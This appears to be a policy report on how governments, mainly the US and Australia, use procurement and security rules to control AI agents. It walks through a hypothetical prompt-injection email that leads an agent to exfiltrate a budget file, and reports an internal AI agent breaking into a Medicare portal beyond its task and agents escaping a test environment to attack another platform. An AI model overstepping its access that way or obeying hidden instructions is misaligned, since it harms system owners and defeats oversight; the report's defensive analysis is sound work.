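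GSA has a reasonable argument for leaving some of this out. The right permissions depend on the job, and an agency controls much of the access through its own systems and security authorizations, such as those under FedRAMP. The contractor must also provide guidance and technical capability where compliance depends on how the agency configures the product. But the argument does not apply to tests for prompt injection, which are useful for any agent that reads outside material. A central buyer can write such a test better than dozens of agencies working separately, and a common test would give vendors a single target. The government's right to test for "other factors" does not give vendors a target, because the government can choose its own benchmarks and has not announced a passing score for attacks.

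### Objections and GSA's changes

Industry's main complaint about the June draft was that it put duties on the wrong company. Palantir, whose platform lets customers use other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of a third party's AI. Palantir also argued that GSA had no authority to make a government-wide rule and urged the agency to withdraw the clause, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

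GSA kept the clause and left the main contractor responsible, but it relaxed the duty to vet subcontractors, requiring only best efforts. Palantir is right that it cannot retrain another company's model, but it chooses which models to offer and helps determine what an agent on its platform can access. If the platform provider were not responsible for those decisions, an agency would often have nobody to hold to account, because it has no contract with the model's developer.

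Nvidia raised the opposite problem, that the June draft would have imposed the duties on a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download, even though that developer may never see government data. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," wrote Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's chief external affairs officer. The final flow-down follows this principle closely.

Microsoft was also concerned about open models. In July, Microsoft and Palantir were among more than 230 companies that joined Nvidia in signing a letter on the subject. They argued that closed models can be breached, or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. BSA, a trade group for software companies, asked GSA to drop the foreign-origin restrictions on open-source components. GSA's exception for fully open models and open-source components only partly meets these requests, because for most of the best-known open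 models, only the weights are public.

Other contractors objected to the terms on agents' records. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell commercial products to the government, told GSA in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that a contractor could not force a model's developer to disclose intermediate steps. The final text accordingly requires disclosure only of what the system records. This is fair to the contractor, but it lets a vendor reduce what it must disclose by recording less, and a good log is one of the few ways to reconstruct an attack.

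Civil liberties groups focused on ideology. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Upturn wrote to GSA that the "unbiased AI principles" were one of their key concerns. GSA removed the list of principles, but vendors must still provide documents about them on request.

*‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports reactions to the shorter version. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology expected it to have "significantly fewer harmful effects", but thought officials could still use it to pressure a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the EFF said she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and that people could understand "ideological content" very differently. This vagueness could also harm security work, because a vendor that fears an unpredictable political test may spend its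 effort on passing that test instead of defending against injection attacks.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, had the clearest success among these critics. In July she proposed a test for deciding which records about the government's use of AI deserve protection, and GSA adopted nearly the same one. The critics mostly argued about liability, open models, data and ideology. None of the objections described here would have required vendors to make their agents harder to hijack.

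### Vendors since October

When Will asked for reactions in early October, Palantir and Nvidia did not respond and Microsoft declined to comment. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, welcomed "many improvements" but said parts of the clause could still keep technology companies out of the government market. None of the October coverage mentions a vendor that changed an agent because of the clause or gave up its GSA contracts.

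It is early to expect either. GSA did not plan to add the clause to its largest set of standard contracts, the Multiple Award Schedule, until 6 November. For contracts signed earlier, the contracting officer decides whether to include it. Some companies also warned in August that they might seek government business outside GSA's contracts, which would let them keep selling to agencies without accepting the clause.

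The clause may also influence vendors through private buyers. Zava, who advises companies on running AI, recommends that they copy the clause's terms on successor models and testing when they renew their contracts, but warns that they lack GSA's bargaining power. If many companies did so, vendors would face the same demands from customers who pay full price. Those customers could also add the injection tests that GSA left out.

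## Security baselines for agents on government systems

GSA's clause leaves much of an agent's security to other rules. For software that runs on a vendor's servers, the main rules come from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). The US government created FedRAMP in 2011 so that agencies would not each have to check the same cloud service. A vendor goes through one review against a common security baseline, and every agency can reuse the results.

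### How FedRAMP certifies a cloud service

FedRAMP certifies a service, and each agency that wants to use it then signs its own authorization to operate. FedRAMP also called its own decision an authorization until May 2026, when it changed the term to avoid confusion (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, 2026). Certifications now come in four classes. Class A is a new entry level, and classes B, C and D replace the old low, moderate and high levels. Class C, the most common, covers sensitive but unclassified information.

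The baseline draws on a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On FedRAMP's older route, Rev5, vendors mostly describe in writing how they implement each control. On the newer route, 20x, they show measurable results for "Key Security Indicators", such as restricting network traffic, logging changes and managing accounts automatically.

In June, FedRAMP (2026) published the rules for the 20x procedure. The vendor lists its product in a public catalogue, the FedRAMP Marketplace, and chooses a class. It must set up at least two automated checks for each indicator for Class C, and at least four for Class D. A FedRAMP-recognized assessor examines the service no more than three months before the vendor applies. The vendor then submits a package of evidence, which it must have checked within the past seven days, and FedRAMP decides whether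 to certify the service. An agency reads the same package and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for its own data.

After certification, the vendor must keep looking for vulnerabilities, report incidents, publish regular security reports and undergo an independent assessment every year. FedRAMP reminds agencies that they must also monitor the services they use.

Security baselines mostly test how well the vendor protects its own cloud. They can stop an intruder from breaking into OpenAI's servers and reading an agency's chats, but they are much less useful against prompt injection, which works without a break-in.

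### Priority for AI services

FedRAMP (2025) described itself as having been in crisis in late 2024. Reviews took more than a year, sometimes almost two, and just over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years. In March 2025 GSA, which houses the program, announced 20x, a new route that does not require an agency to sponsor the vendor. 20x opened to all vendors in summer 2026, and FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) sets 11 June 2027 as the last day for new Rev5 applications.

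In August 2025 FedRAMP (2025) began to put some AI services at the front of the queue. To qualify, a service had to be a conversational AI product for routine use by federal workers and meet five criteria:

- business features such as single sign-on and access based on a user's role
- separation of each customer's data
- demand from at least five large agencies, or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers
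- availability through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule
- the ability to meet the 20x requirements within two months

None of the criteria concerns what an AI system may do on its own, which is understandable for a policy about chatbots.

ChatGPT joined the priority list on 2 September 2025, and OpenAI planned to finish certification by early November. FedRAMP dates the certification to 9 January 2026. A government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November probably explains part of the delay. The first certification was evidently at the low level, because GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) forecast three low-level AI authorizations for January and OpenAI (2026) announced moderate-level certification on 27 April.

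Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, was second on the list, according to *Perplexity becomes second AI platform cleared for FedRAMP prioritization* (Nazzaro, 2025). By 1 February 2026, about two and a half months later, it had a FedRAMP certification at the low level. The table shows the position in early November and draws mainly on *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026).

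| Product | Certification |
|---|---|
| Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform | Class C, the first under the full 20x rules |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform | Class C, from the 20x pilot |
| Vanta's compliance platform, sold as "agentic" | Class C, from the 20x pilot |
| Google's Gemini for Government | Class B, from the 20x pilot |
| An Anthropic product | In process |

Anthropic's application is separate from the high-level authorization that Claude received in June 2025. *Vanta's Cloud Offering Achieves FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* (Edwards, 2026) reported Vanta's certification in July. The certification shows that FedRAMP does not exclude a product just because it includes agents.

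Certification also matters commercially, even to a vendor that charges agencies a dollar, because GSA requires it for the OneGov discount program.

### How new models and agent features arrive

A certification applies to the whole cloud service, so a vendor can add a new model without repeating the certification process. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to the public on 9 July 2026 and to federal customers a day later, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026). By the end of the month, all staff at the Department of Health and Human Services could use several of them.

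Vendors once needed the government's permission before making a significant change to a certified service. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced that they could notify agencies instead. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) requires notice of "adaptive" changes, a middle category, within ten business days after the vendor finishes the change. FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* gives the example of adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to any new service, which appears to be an adaptive change. If so, an agency's agent could run on a new model for two weeks before the agency receives notice.

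The notice must summarize any new risks, but by the time it arrives, strangers' emails may already have reached the new model. GSA's clause offers agencies a trial period before a vendor replaces a model, but only in contracts that include it. FedRAMP's approach does have a security benefit, because newer models often resist prompt injection better and an agency that waited months for permission would keep using the weaker one.

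Agent features have arrived gradually. In October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* listed only one agent that all its federal customers could use, the command-line version of its programming agent, Codex. Customers had to run a specific pre-release version with a settings file they could not change. By late November, OpenAI also listed a desktop app with automations, plug-ins, and modes called Work and Codex. ChatGPT in a web browser still offered only chat.

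OpenAI therefore provides agents within its certified service. FedRAMP's log of rule changes has no entry on agents through mid-November, so assessors presumably examine agents against the same indicators as other cloud software. A ministry could not infer from the certification that anyone had tested the agent against hidden instructions.

### What OpenAI changed for government customers

OpenAI runs its FedRAMP version at a separate government address, with extra restrictions on access and features. The change most relevant to prompt injection is that web search uses stored copies of pages instead of visiting the live web.

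This closes one route for stealing data. Suppose the hidden paragraph in the conference invitation tells the agent to open a web address containing the budget's main figures. An agent with live browsing would send those figures to the attacker's server by requesting the page, while an agent limited to stored pages would not make the request. But stored pages can still contain hidden instructions, and the agent might have other ways to send data out. The official also gets older search results.

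FedRAMP probably led OpenAI to assemble and enforce these controls, but OpenAI had other reasons to develop them. *Running Codex safely* describes a similar setup for OpenAI's own use of Codex, in which Codex reads web pages only from a cache and needs approval to connect to unfamiliar domains. OpenAI also lets other organizations' administrators enforce rules on approvals, web search and permitted tools, so an ordinary business customer can get much of the same protection, but only if its administrator turns it on.

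The government version's restrictions may not last, because OpenAI wants that version to match the commercial product as closely as possible. FedRAMP also wants fewer separate government versions, and described the old permission rule as one of the largest incentives for creating them. If government and business customers used one version, a safeguard built for agencies would reach everyone, and agencies would receive new agent functions as soon as everyone else did.

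FedRAMP's strongest threat is to keep a vendor out. Its director, Pete Waterman, said in July that he didn't want companies with a poor approach to information security "in the federal marketplace". He was speaking after OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's ChatGPT was still certified in November.

### Rules and advice written for agents

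NIST is working on security control overlays specifically for agents. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls that adapts the general catalogue to a particular use. In August 2025 NIST proposed separate overlays for single agents and for systems of several agents. Multi-agent systems need their own controls because one agent's output becomes another's input. An agent that reads an official's email might have no access to the budget, but it could pass a hidden instruction from a message to an agent that does.

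NIST has published an outline for only one overlay, which covers predictive AI, or systems that forecast or classify. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated in October 2026, lists no draft for either kind of agent. The title follows a September executive order directing agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked companies and researchers how to secure agents, including against prompt injection. In February it launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which promotes voluntary industry standards and research on agents' security and identity. The joint guidance from CISA and its allied counterparts is more immediately useful to an agency but is also voluntary.

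Congress has gone further for the military. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and write that framework into its contract rules. The framework is to build on existing requirements, including CMMC, the Pentagon's certification scheme for contractors' own networks. It covers threats such as model tampering and poisoned training data. Contractors don't have to follow it until the Pentagon puts it into their contracts.

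The British government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover AI systems from design to retirement and apply to both developers and the organizations that run the systems. Under the code, an AI system should get only the permissions it needs on other systems, and its operator should log what it does. The European standards body ETSI based a technical specification, and later the European standard EN 304 223, on the code. A purchasing officer can make such a standard binding on a vendor by citing it in the contract.

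Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organizations to limit an agent's tools and data before deploying it, and to decide which actions need a person's approval. It also warns that people tend to trust a system that has worked well before, so an approval step can become a formality.

| Document | Legal force |
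|---|---|
| FedRAMP's certification rules | Binding on vendors that want certification |
| NIST's general control baselines | Binding on US civilian agencies |
| NIST's overlays for agents | Unfinished; guidance unless an agency or FedRAMP adopts them |
| CAISI's standards work | Voluntary |
| Joint guidance from CISA and its allies | Advice |
| Pentagon's AI security framework | Binding on contractors once it is in their contracts |
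| British code and ETSI standard | Voluntary unless a contract or law requires them |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Voluntary |

The binding rules are therefore mostly general, while the advice deals with AI agents directly. American agencies that want controls for AI agents have to choose and enforce their own.

### Four controls against the hidden email

Four controls recur in this advice: a separate identity for the agent, least privilege, human approval and logging. Each would have affected the theft of the finance ministry's budget differently. In that theft, the agent read a stranger's email, searched the shared drive and sent out a file.

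With a separate identity, the agent works under its own account instead of the official's. The drive can then block a request from the agent that it would allow from her. If administrators copy all her permissions to the new account, the attack still succeeds, but they can see afterwards that the agent sent the file, and they can disable its account without locking her out of her own.

Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task requires. Summarizing new messages requires permission to read the inbox, but not to search the drive or send mail. With only that permission, the agent's first command would fail and the budget would stay where it was. This control is the most dependable of the four because it works even if nobody notices the attack. It also reduces the agent's usefulness the most, since an official who wants the agent to answer her mail has to let it send mail.

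Human approval would come at the last step, before the email was sent. The official would see a request to send the budget to an unfamiliar address and would presumably refuse. But if the agent asked her to approve fifty harmless messages every morning, she might approve this one without reading it. She would be more likely to read each request if the agent asked only about new outside addresses and attachments.

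OpenAI uses an automated reviewer to handle approvals for its own use of Codex, which lets routine work continue and stops riskier actions. This saves staff time, but if the reviewer is also a language model, a well-written hidden instruction might fool both the agent and the reviewer.

If the agent's log covers what it reads as well as what it does, investigators could trace the theft of the budget to the malicious email and delete copies of that email from other officials' inboxes. Logging would not have prevented this theft, but an alarm triggered by unusual log entries might stop the next one.

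FedRAMP's indicators include account management and logging, but they apply to the vendor's service. The agency decides whether the agent may open files on the agency's shared drive. An agency can therefore buy a certified agent, give it far too much access, and lose a budget file without the vendor breaking any FedRAMP rule.

### Microsoft's authorization despite reviewers' doubts

A ProPublica investigation published in March 2026 shows how a review can fail even at what FedRAMP was designed to check. The investigation covered GCC High, a Microsoft cloud for sensitive government data that includes email and Teams. The Justice Department approved GCC High in early 2020, and FedRAMP began its own review that April.

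FedRAMP's reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers. They agreed to start with email alone, but former reviewers said that Microsoft never supplied enough detail even for that. After 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended the process in October 2023.

Microsoft objected, and the Justice Department took its side. Waterman restarted the review after he became director in 2024, and a new team examined only two of the many services in GCC High. The team found basic problems with how Microsoft searched for and fixed vulnerabilities, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, mainly because several agencies already used it. The authorization came with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks.

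Microsoft says that it provided comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. That may explain some of the delay, but reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied such detail.

Assessors were also in an awkward position, because the vendor hires and pays them. A former reviewer said that two firms that had assessed GCC High told FedRAMP privately that they could not get the information they needed from Microsoft. One of them, Kratos, denies that it would approve a product it could not fully examine. GSA told ProPublica that being hired and paid by the vendor creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards.

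The case shows how a buyer loses leverage over time. In 2020 FedRAMP could have refused GCC High with little harm to anyone but Microsoft, but by 2024 a refusal would have disrupted the agencies and defense contractors that relied on it. The same could happen with AI, since agencies can adopt new models and agent features quickly under an existing certification. FedRAMP says agencies already use products from the 20x pilot widely, but it lacks data on how widely.

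ProPublica's 2025 reporting led Microsoft to stop using engineers in China to maintain government cloud systems, a change the review had not achieved. Justice Department officials learned from that reporting that the practice extended to their own systems.

The 20x route would address part of the problem with GCC High, because automated checks could show whether data is encrypted without years of argument about diagrams. But FedRAMP (2026) found in its pilot that assessors were unsure how deep and broad their tests should be. They would face the same uncertainty with an agent, since a test of ten known attacks and a test of ten thousand could both count as a check.

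### Too few people to check vendors and agents

When ProPublica investigated FedRAMP after the Trump administration's cuts, the program had about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million. Former staff called it little more than a rubber stamp. GSA said FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide for themselves. That leaves the hardest judgment to agencies, which often lack the staff for a thorough review.

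Agencies also need people to supervise running agents. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, who leads IT security work at the Agriculture Department, said keeping a person in the loop was "untenable" because the department no longer had the staff or contract support. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas wanted agents to do the work and report back. The department is one of two agencies that can now use Perplexity under its new certification.

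Rojas wanted agents to have "minimal privileges, minimal role", and would let them work without human involvement only where an agency had analyzed its networks, monitored them continuously and isolated a protected zone. He also said that vendors would have to "really up their game" and called for national regulation of AI. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, still favored human review.

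Rojas's plan works best for narrow jobs, such as sorting incoming forms inside a closed network. An agent that answers the public has to send messages outside that network. If no person approves those messages, the agency would depend on automatic filters and the model's resistance to hidden instructions.

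## Australia's rules for officials and an AI agent's breach of a Medicare portal

An agency can limit what its own agents do, but agents run by others can also reach its systems. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Australia already had rules on AI in government, but they applied to agencies and their staff, so they did not cover this agent, which OpenAI was running for its own purposes.

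### What agencies must do before they use an agent

The Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technology policy for the federal government, issued its Policy for the responsible use of AI in government in 2024. A second version took effect on 15 December 2025. Each agency must name officials who are accountable for its use of AI and publish a statement about that use. The second version phases in further duties, including training staff, keeping a register of the more significant uses, and naming an owner and completing an impact assessment for each of those uses.

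Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, commits in its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* to using these technologies in a way that is "safe, responsible, transparent, fair, ethical and legal". A vendor could not tell from this commitment which safeguards to build into an agent.

The Digital Transformation Agency's guidance on public AI tools such as ChatGPT is a workplace rule. Staff may generally enter routine information, which the government labels OFFICIAL, but must not enter sensitive or classified material. An official who connected a public agent to her whole mailbox would probably break this rule on the first day, because the agent would read any sensitive email that arrived.

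The Protective Security Policy Framework, run by the Department of Home Affairs, has the most force. Before a system handles government data, a designated official must authorize it and accept the remaining risk. The official judges the system against a manual of controls from the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security and electronic intelligence agency. The head of Home Affairs can also issue directions that agencies must follow, and used this power to ban DeepSeek.

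If the finance ministry in the earlier example were Australian, it would therefore need an authorization for its email agent and, if the use was significant enough, an impact assessment. The ministry would be responsible for both, and the vendor would have to help only if it wanted the sale.

### What the agent did

Much of the detail about the breach comes from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts the intrusion between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body, and then turned to the Medicare portal.

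The portal lets anyone download health statistics without an account, as Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) points out. The agent was therefore free to use the public part of the site. But it found a flaw that let it give the server instructions, and it used that flaw to go beyond the public part.

The agent broke into a server while working on an ordinary research task, and none of the accounts mentions prompt injection or an outside attacker. The agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the breach is weak evidence of how often the products that agencies buy would do the same.

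OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said there was no evidence of access to personal records. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files.

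Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that the agent may have compromised three other systems besides the Medicare portal, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives a total of four. Both accounts describe the Medicare intrusion in much more detail than the other possible intrusions.

### Why notice took until September

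The table combines the timelines of Information Age and Bot Mutiny, in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
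| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learn of the breach |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | News of the breach becomes public |

For nearly eight of the twelve weeks before the email, OpenAI had not documented what had happened. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs and found the intrusion. Services Australia apparently had not noticed the intrusion either.

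OpenAI then took another four weeks to write to the agencies. According to Bot Mutiny, the company said it had wanted to finish investigating before sending them a full report, and admitted it should have shared its early findings sooner. The delay mattered even though the agent had taken little, because anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it in the meantime.

No contract or AI-specific reporting rule appears to have set a deadline for reporting the breach. Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk* only asks members of the public who find a flaw to tell the agency "as soon as possible". Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said Altman did not mention the breach.

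After OpenAI's delay in disclosing the incident, the government took nine more days to inform the prime minister's office. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet examined both delays. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks. Officials did not consider the wider implications early because they were unsure whether this was a new kind of incident.

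### Whether a contract could have bound OpenAI

The agent was almost certainly not working under a government contract. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the access occurred "during internal training and evaluation", and none of the official statements mentions an agency that ordered the work. Rules for officials could not have applied to it. Even a complete ban on OpenAI's products in government offices would not have prevented the breach, because the agent got in through a public website.

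A government contract for a different product might still have helped. OpenAI sells to American agencies and has sought a larger role in Australia, where it launched a national program to support AI infrastructure and train workers (OpenAI, 2025). A government that buys ChatGPT licenses could require the company, as a condition of the sale, to report unauthorized access by any of its AI systems, including those still in training.

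If such a clause had given OpenAI 72 hours from discovery to give notice, counting from 12 August, the notice would have been due on 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI sent its email. If the clause had also named a contact who was on duty at all times, the notice would have gone to that person instead of a public inbox. Services Australia could then have closed the flaw almost a month earlier.

The Australian clause would have to be unusually broad. The duties in the US General Services Administration's clause concern the product the agency buys and the government data it handles, so they would probably not cover a training run. The Australian clause would also have to protect every agency, because a contract with the Treasury, for example, would otherwise give Services Australia no right to be told.

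Faster notice would not have prevented the intrusion. To prevent it, the contract would have to restrict how OpenAI trains its models, perhaps by keeping agents in training off the live internet or blocking attempts to break into sites. An agency would find it hard to check compliance, and a vendor might reasonably refuse to redesign its research for one customer. If the vendor broke the terms, the government could do little more than withhold its own business. The contract also would not bind a company that sells nothing to Australia, and the next agent might belong to one.

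### Securing the portal

An agency can protect a public website from an AI agent without knowing who runs the agent. In late September the government ordered departments to urgently review the security of outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). In its review, PM&C recommended having less old technology and fewer systems that anyone can reach from the internet, and using AI more for defense.

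The Protective Security Policy Framework is therefore more relevant to the breach than the policy on AI, because the framework covers the security of the portal itself. The 2024 audit *Management of cyber security incidents* tested Services Australia against the framework and found it poorly prepared to keep operating or recover after a serious incident. These weaknesses were known before the breach, although the audit did not predict the breach, which disrupted little.

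Purchasing can also help through the ordinary software that agencies buy. An Australian advisory on the cyber risks of advanced AI was addressed to procurement officers as well as security staff, according to Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks*. It advised agencies to secure their supply chains, replace or isolate old systems, and modernize with products that are secure by design and by default. If procurement officers insisted on this, they would put pressure on the makers of web portals but would not change how AI developers train their agents. The portal makers' other customers might then get safer software too.

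The need became clear in October, when the government took several websites down for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find flaws in a widely used programming language.

### What Australia proposed

In April, the Australian Government still planned to rely mainly on existing law. Its *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) described established laws as "the foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks". On 10 November, ministers announced a dedicated AI safety regulator and accepted all 18 recommendations from the review. The table shows how far the main measures had progressed by early December.

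| Measure | Kind | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Security review of outdated systems | Order to departments | Ordered in late September |
| Staff exchanges and technical work with AI developers | Cooperation | Recommendation accepted |
| Deadlines for reporting AI incidents | Legislation | Planned, with no reporting rule or start date yet |
| Regulator with power to impose significant penalties | Legislation | Announced; AI safety legislation planned for 2027 |
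| Independent safety checks of models | Legislation | Announced; the AI Safety Institute would carry them out |
| Crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI model | Criminal law | One of the options for reform |

None of these measures is a condition for selling AI to the government, which sought leverage over AI companies by other means. PM&C recommended that the government keep encouraging them to set up research, training and safety work in Australia, expressly to "maximise leverage". The breach also brought more scrutiny of data center approvals, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). A developer that wants to build data centers in Australia may care more about those approvals than about selling licenses to ministries.

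Accepting the recommendations changed little immediately. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review created no new duty because it only asked officials to consider mandatory reporting. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the ministers went further, announcing that companies would face penalties if they broke security obligations, refused independent checks or failed to notify the government "rapidly" of cyber incidents.

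Such a law could cover OpenAI whether or not it had an Australian government contract. But it would have to apply to agents in training, because duties that began only when a company released a model would not cover an internal agent like this one. A reporting deadline that ran from discovery would not have shortened the first eight weeks of the delay unless the law also required companies to monitor their agents as they run. Enforcing the law against work done abroad could be difficult, though a company with offices and customers in Australia has reason to comply.

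The proposed crime would address a different gap, in hacking laws, which generally require a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorized. Here, an agent chose the method. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. Under the proposal, prosecutors would have to show that the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by its model. The main dispute would be over which steps are reasonable, especially for a developer that tests its agents on the open internet.

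Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would do the testing and investigating: "Where are those people in the plan?" Without such staff, a regulator would depend on the companies' own accounts, much as Services Australia first depended on OpenAI's email.

OpenAI began to change its practices before any of this became law. In late September it promised money for Australian cyber defenses and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then apologized to a parliamentary committee and described new internal measures against rogue agents. The reports mention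 no threat to stop buying from OpenAI. The changes more likely came from public anger, the prospect of legislation, and the Hugging Face attack, which had already given the company reason to tighten its controls.

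## Earlier attempts to raise software security through purchasing

The US government has used its purchasing power to demand more secure software since the 1980s. Three of the four attempts in the table began with a formal rule. The fourth, Microsoft's decision to stop charging extra for certain security logs, followed a breach of government email.

| Attempt | Demand | Check | Penalty | Measured result |
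|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation, 2022 to 2026 | Vendors follow listed development practices | Usually only the vendor's signature | Agencies stop using the product; prosecution for a knowingly false statement | None published |
| CMMC, since 2020 | Contractors secure the networks that hold Pentagon data | Self-assessment, with wider outside audits planned but now suspended | No contract; fraud lawsuits | Earlier audits found widespread failures; no published count of breaches prevented |
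| Microsoft's logs, 2023 | Detailed security logs at no extra charge | Customers can see whether they get the logs | None in law or contract; public criticism | The logs reached ordinary customers too |
| Orange Book, 1983 to about 2000 | Products earn a security rating | Government experts examine the product | Agencies were supposed to buy rated products | Basic controls became common; very few products earned the top rating |

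### Signed statements from software makers

In 2020, Russian state hackers hid malicious code in an update to a network management program from SolarWinds, and several federal agencies installed the update. President Biden responded with an executive order in May 2021. In September 2022 the White House budget office, OMB, told agencies to collect attestations from the makers of their software. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) dates the standard government-wide process to 2024.

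An executive signed CISA's common form to confirm that the company built its software in a secured environment, made a good-faith effort to vet outside code, recorded where components came from, and used automated tools to look for vulnerabilities. The company did not have to attach evidence. If it could not sign, it could submit a plan for closing the gaps. If the agency did not receive an acceptable plan, it was to stop using the product.

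OMB withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026. It said the process was "unproven and burdensome" and "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments", as quoted in Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). OMB also argued that the process had kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and had ignored insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the form and may write contracts that entitle them to a list of a product's software components, according to *OMB Memo Calls for Risk-Based Approach to Software Security* (Edwards, 2026).

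Steve Lipner, who heads the software industry association SAFECode, disagreed about the burden. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, he wrote that the form only required vendors to state that they followed the practices, and that any company with a mature security program would almost certainly meet them. His main complaint was that the form covered only part of NIST's framework for secure development. He valued having one set of demands for the whole government, because a vendor that must answer a different questionnaire from each agency has less time to improve its software.

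Lipner's defense also suggests why the form may have had little effect. Companies that already followed the practices could sign without changing anything. Others had to invest or sign falsely, and nobody knows how many did either, because agencies rarely had evidence to inspect. OMB was right to call the process unproven, but it gave no measurements showing that the process had failed.

The form would have done little to secure AI agents in any case. The vendor of the finance ministry's email agent could have signed it truthfully and still sold an agent vulnerable to prompt injection, which careful development does not prevent.

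### The Pentagon's plan to inspect its contractors

The Pentagon relied on contractors' word for years before it created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* explains that since 2017, contractors that handle controlled unclassified information have had to follow a NIST standard for protecting it. Such information is sensitive but not secret, and includes some technical data on weapons. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general examined ten research contractors and found all of them in violation.

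For most of these contractors, CMMC added an inspection but no new security requirements. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, describes CMMC's three levels.

| Level | Information the contractor handles | Security requirements | Planned check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information not meant for the public | 15 | Self-assessment every year |
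| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | Self-assessment or, for defense-related information, an outside assessment every three years |
| 3 | Controlled information that needs more protection | 134 | Pentagon assessment every three years |

At every level, the company also had to affirm each year that it still complied. An outside assessor would read the company's policies and technical records, interview employees and test some of the controls. A company without the required level could not win the contract.

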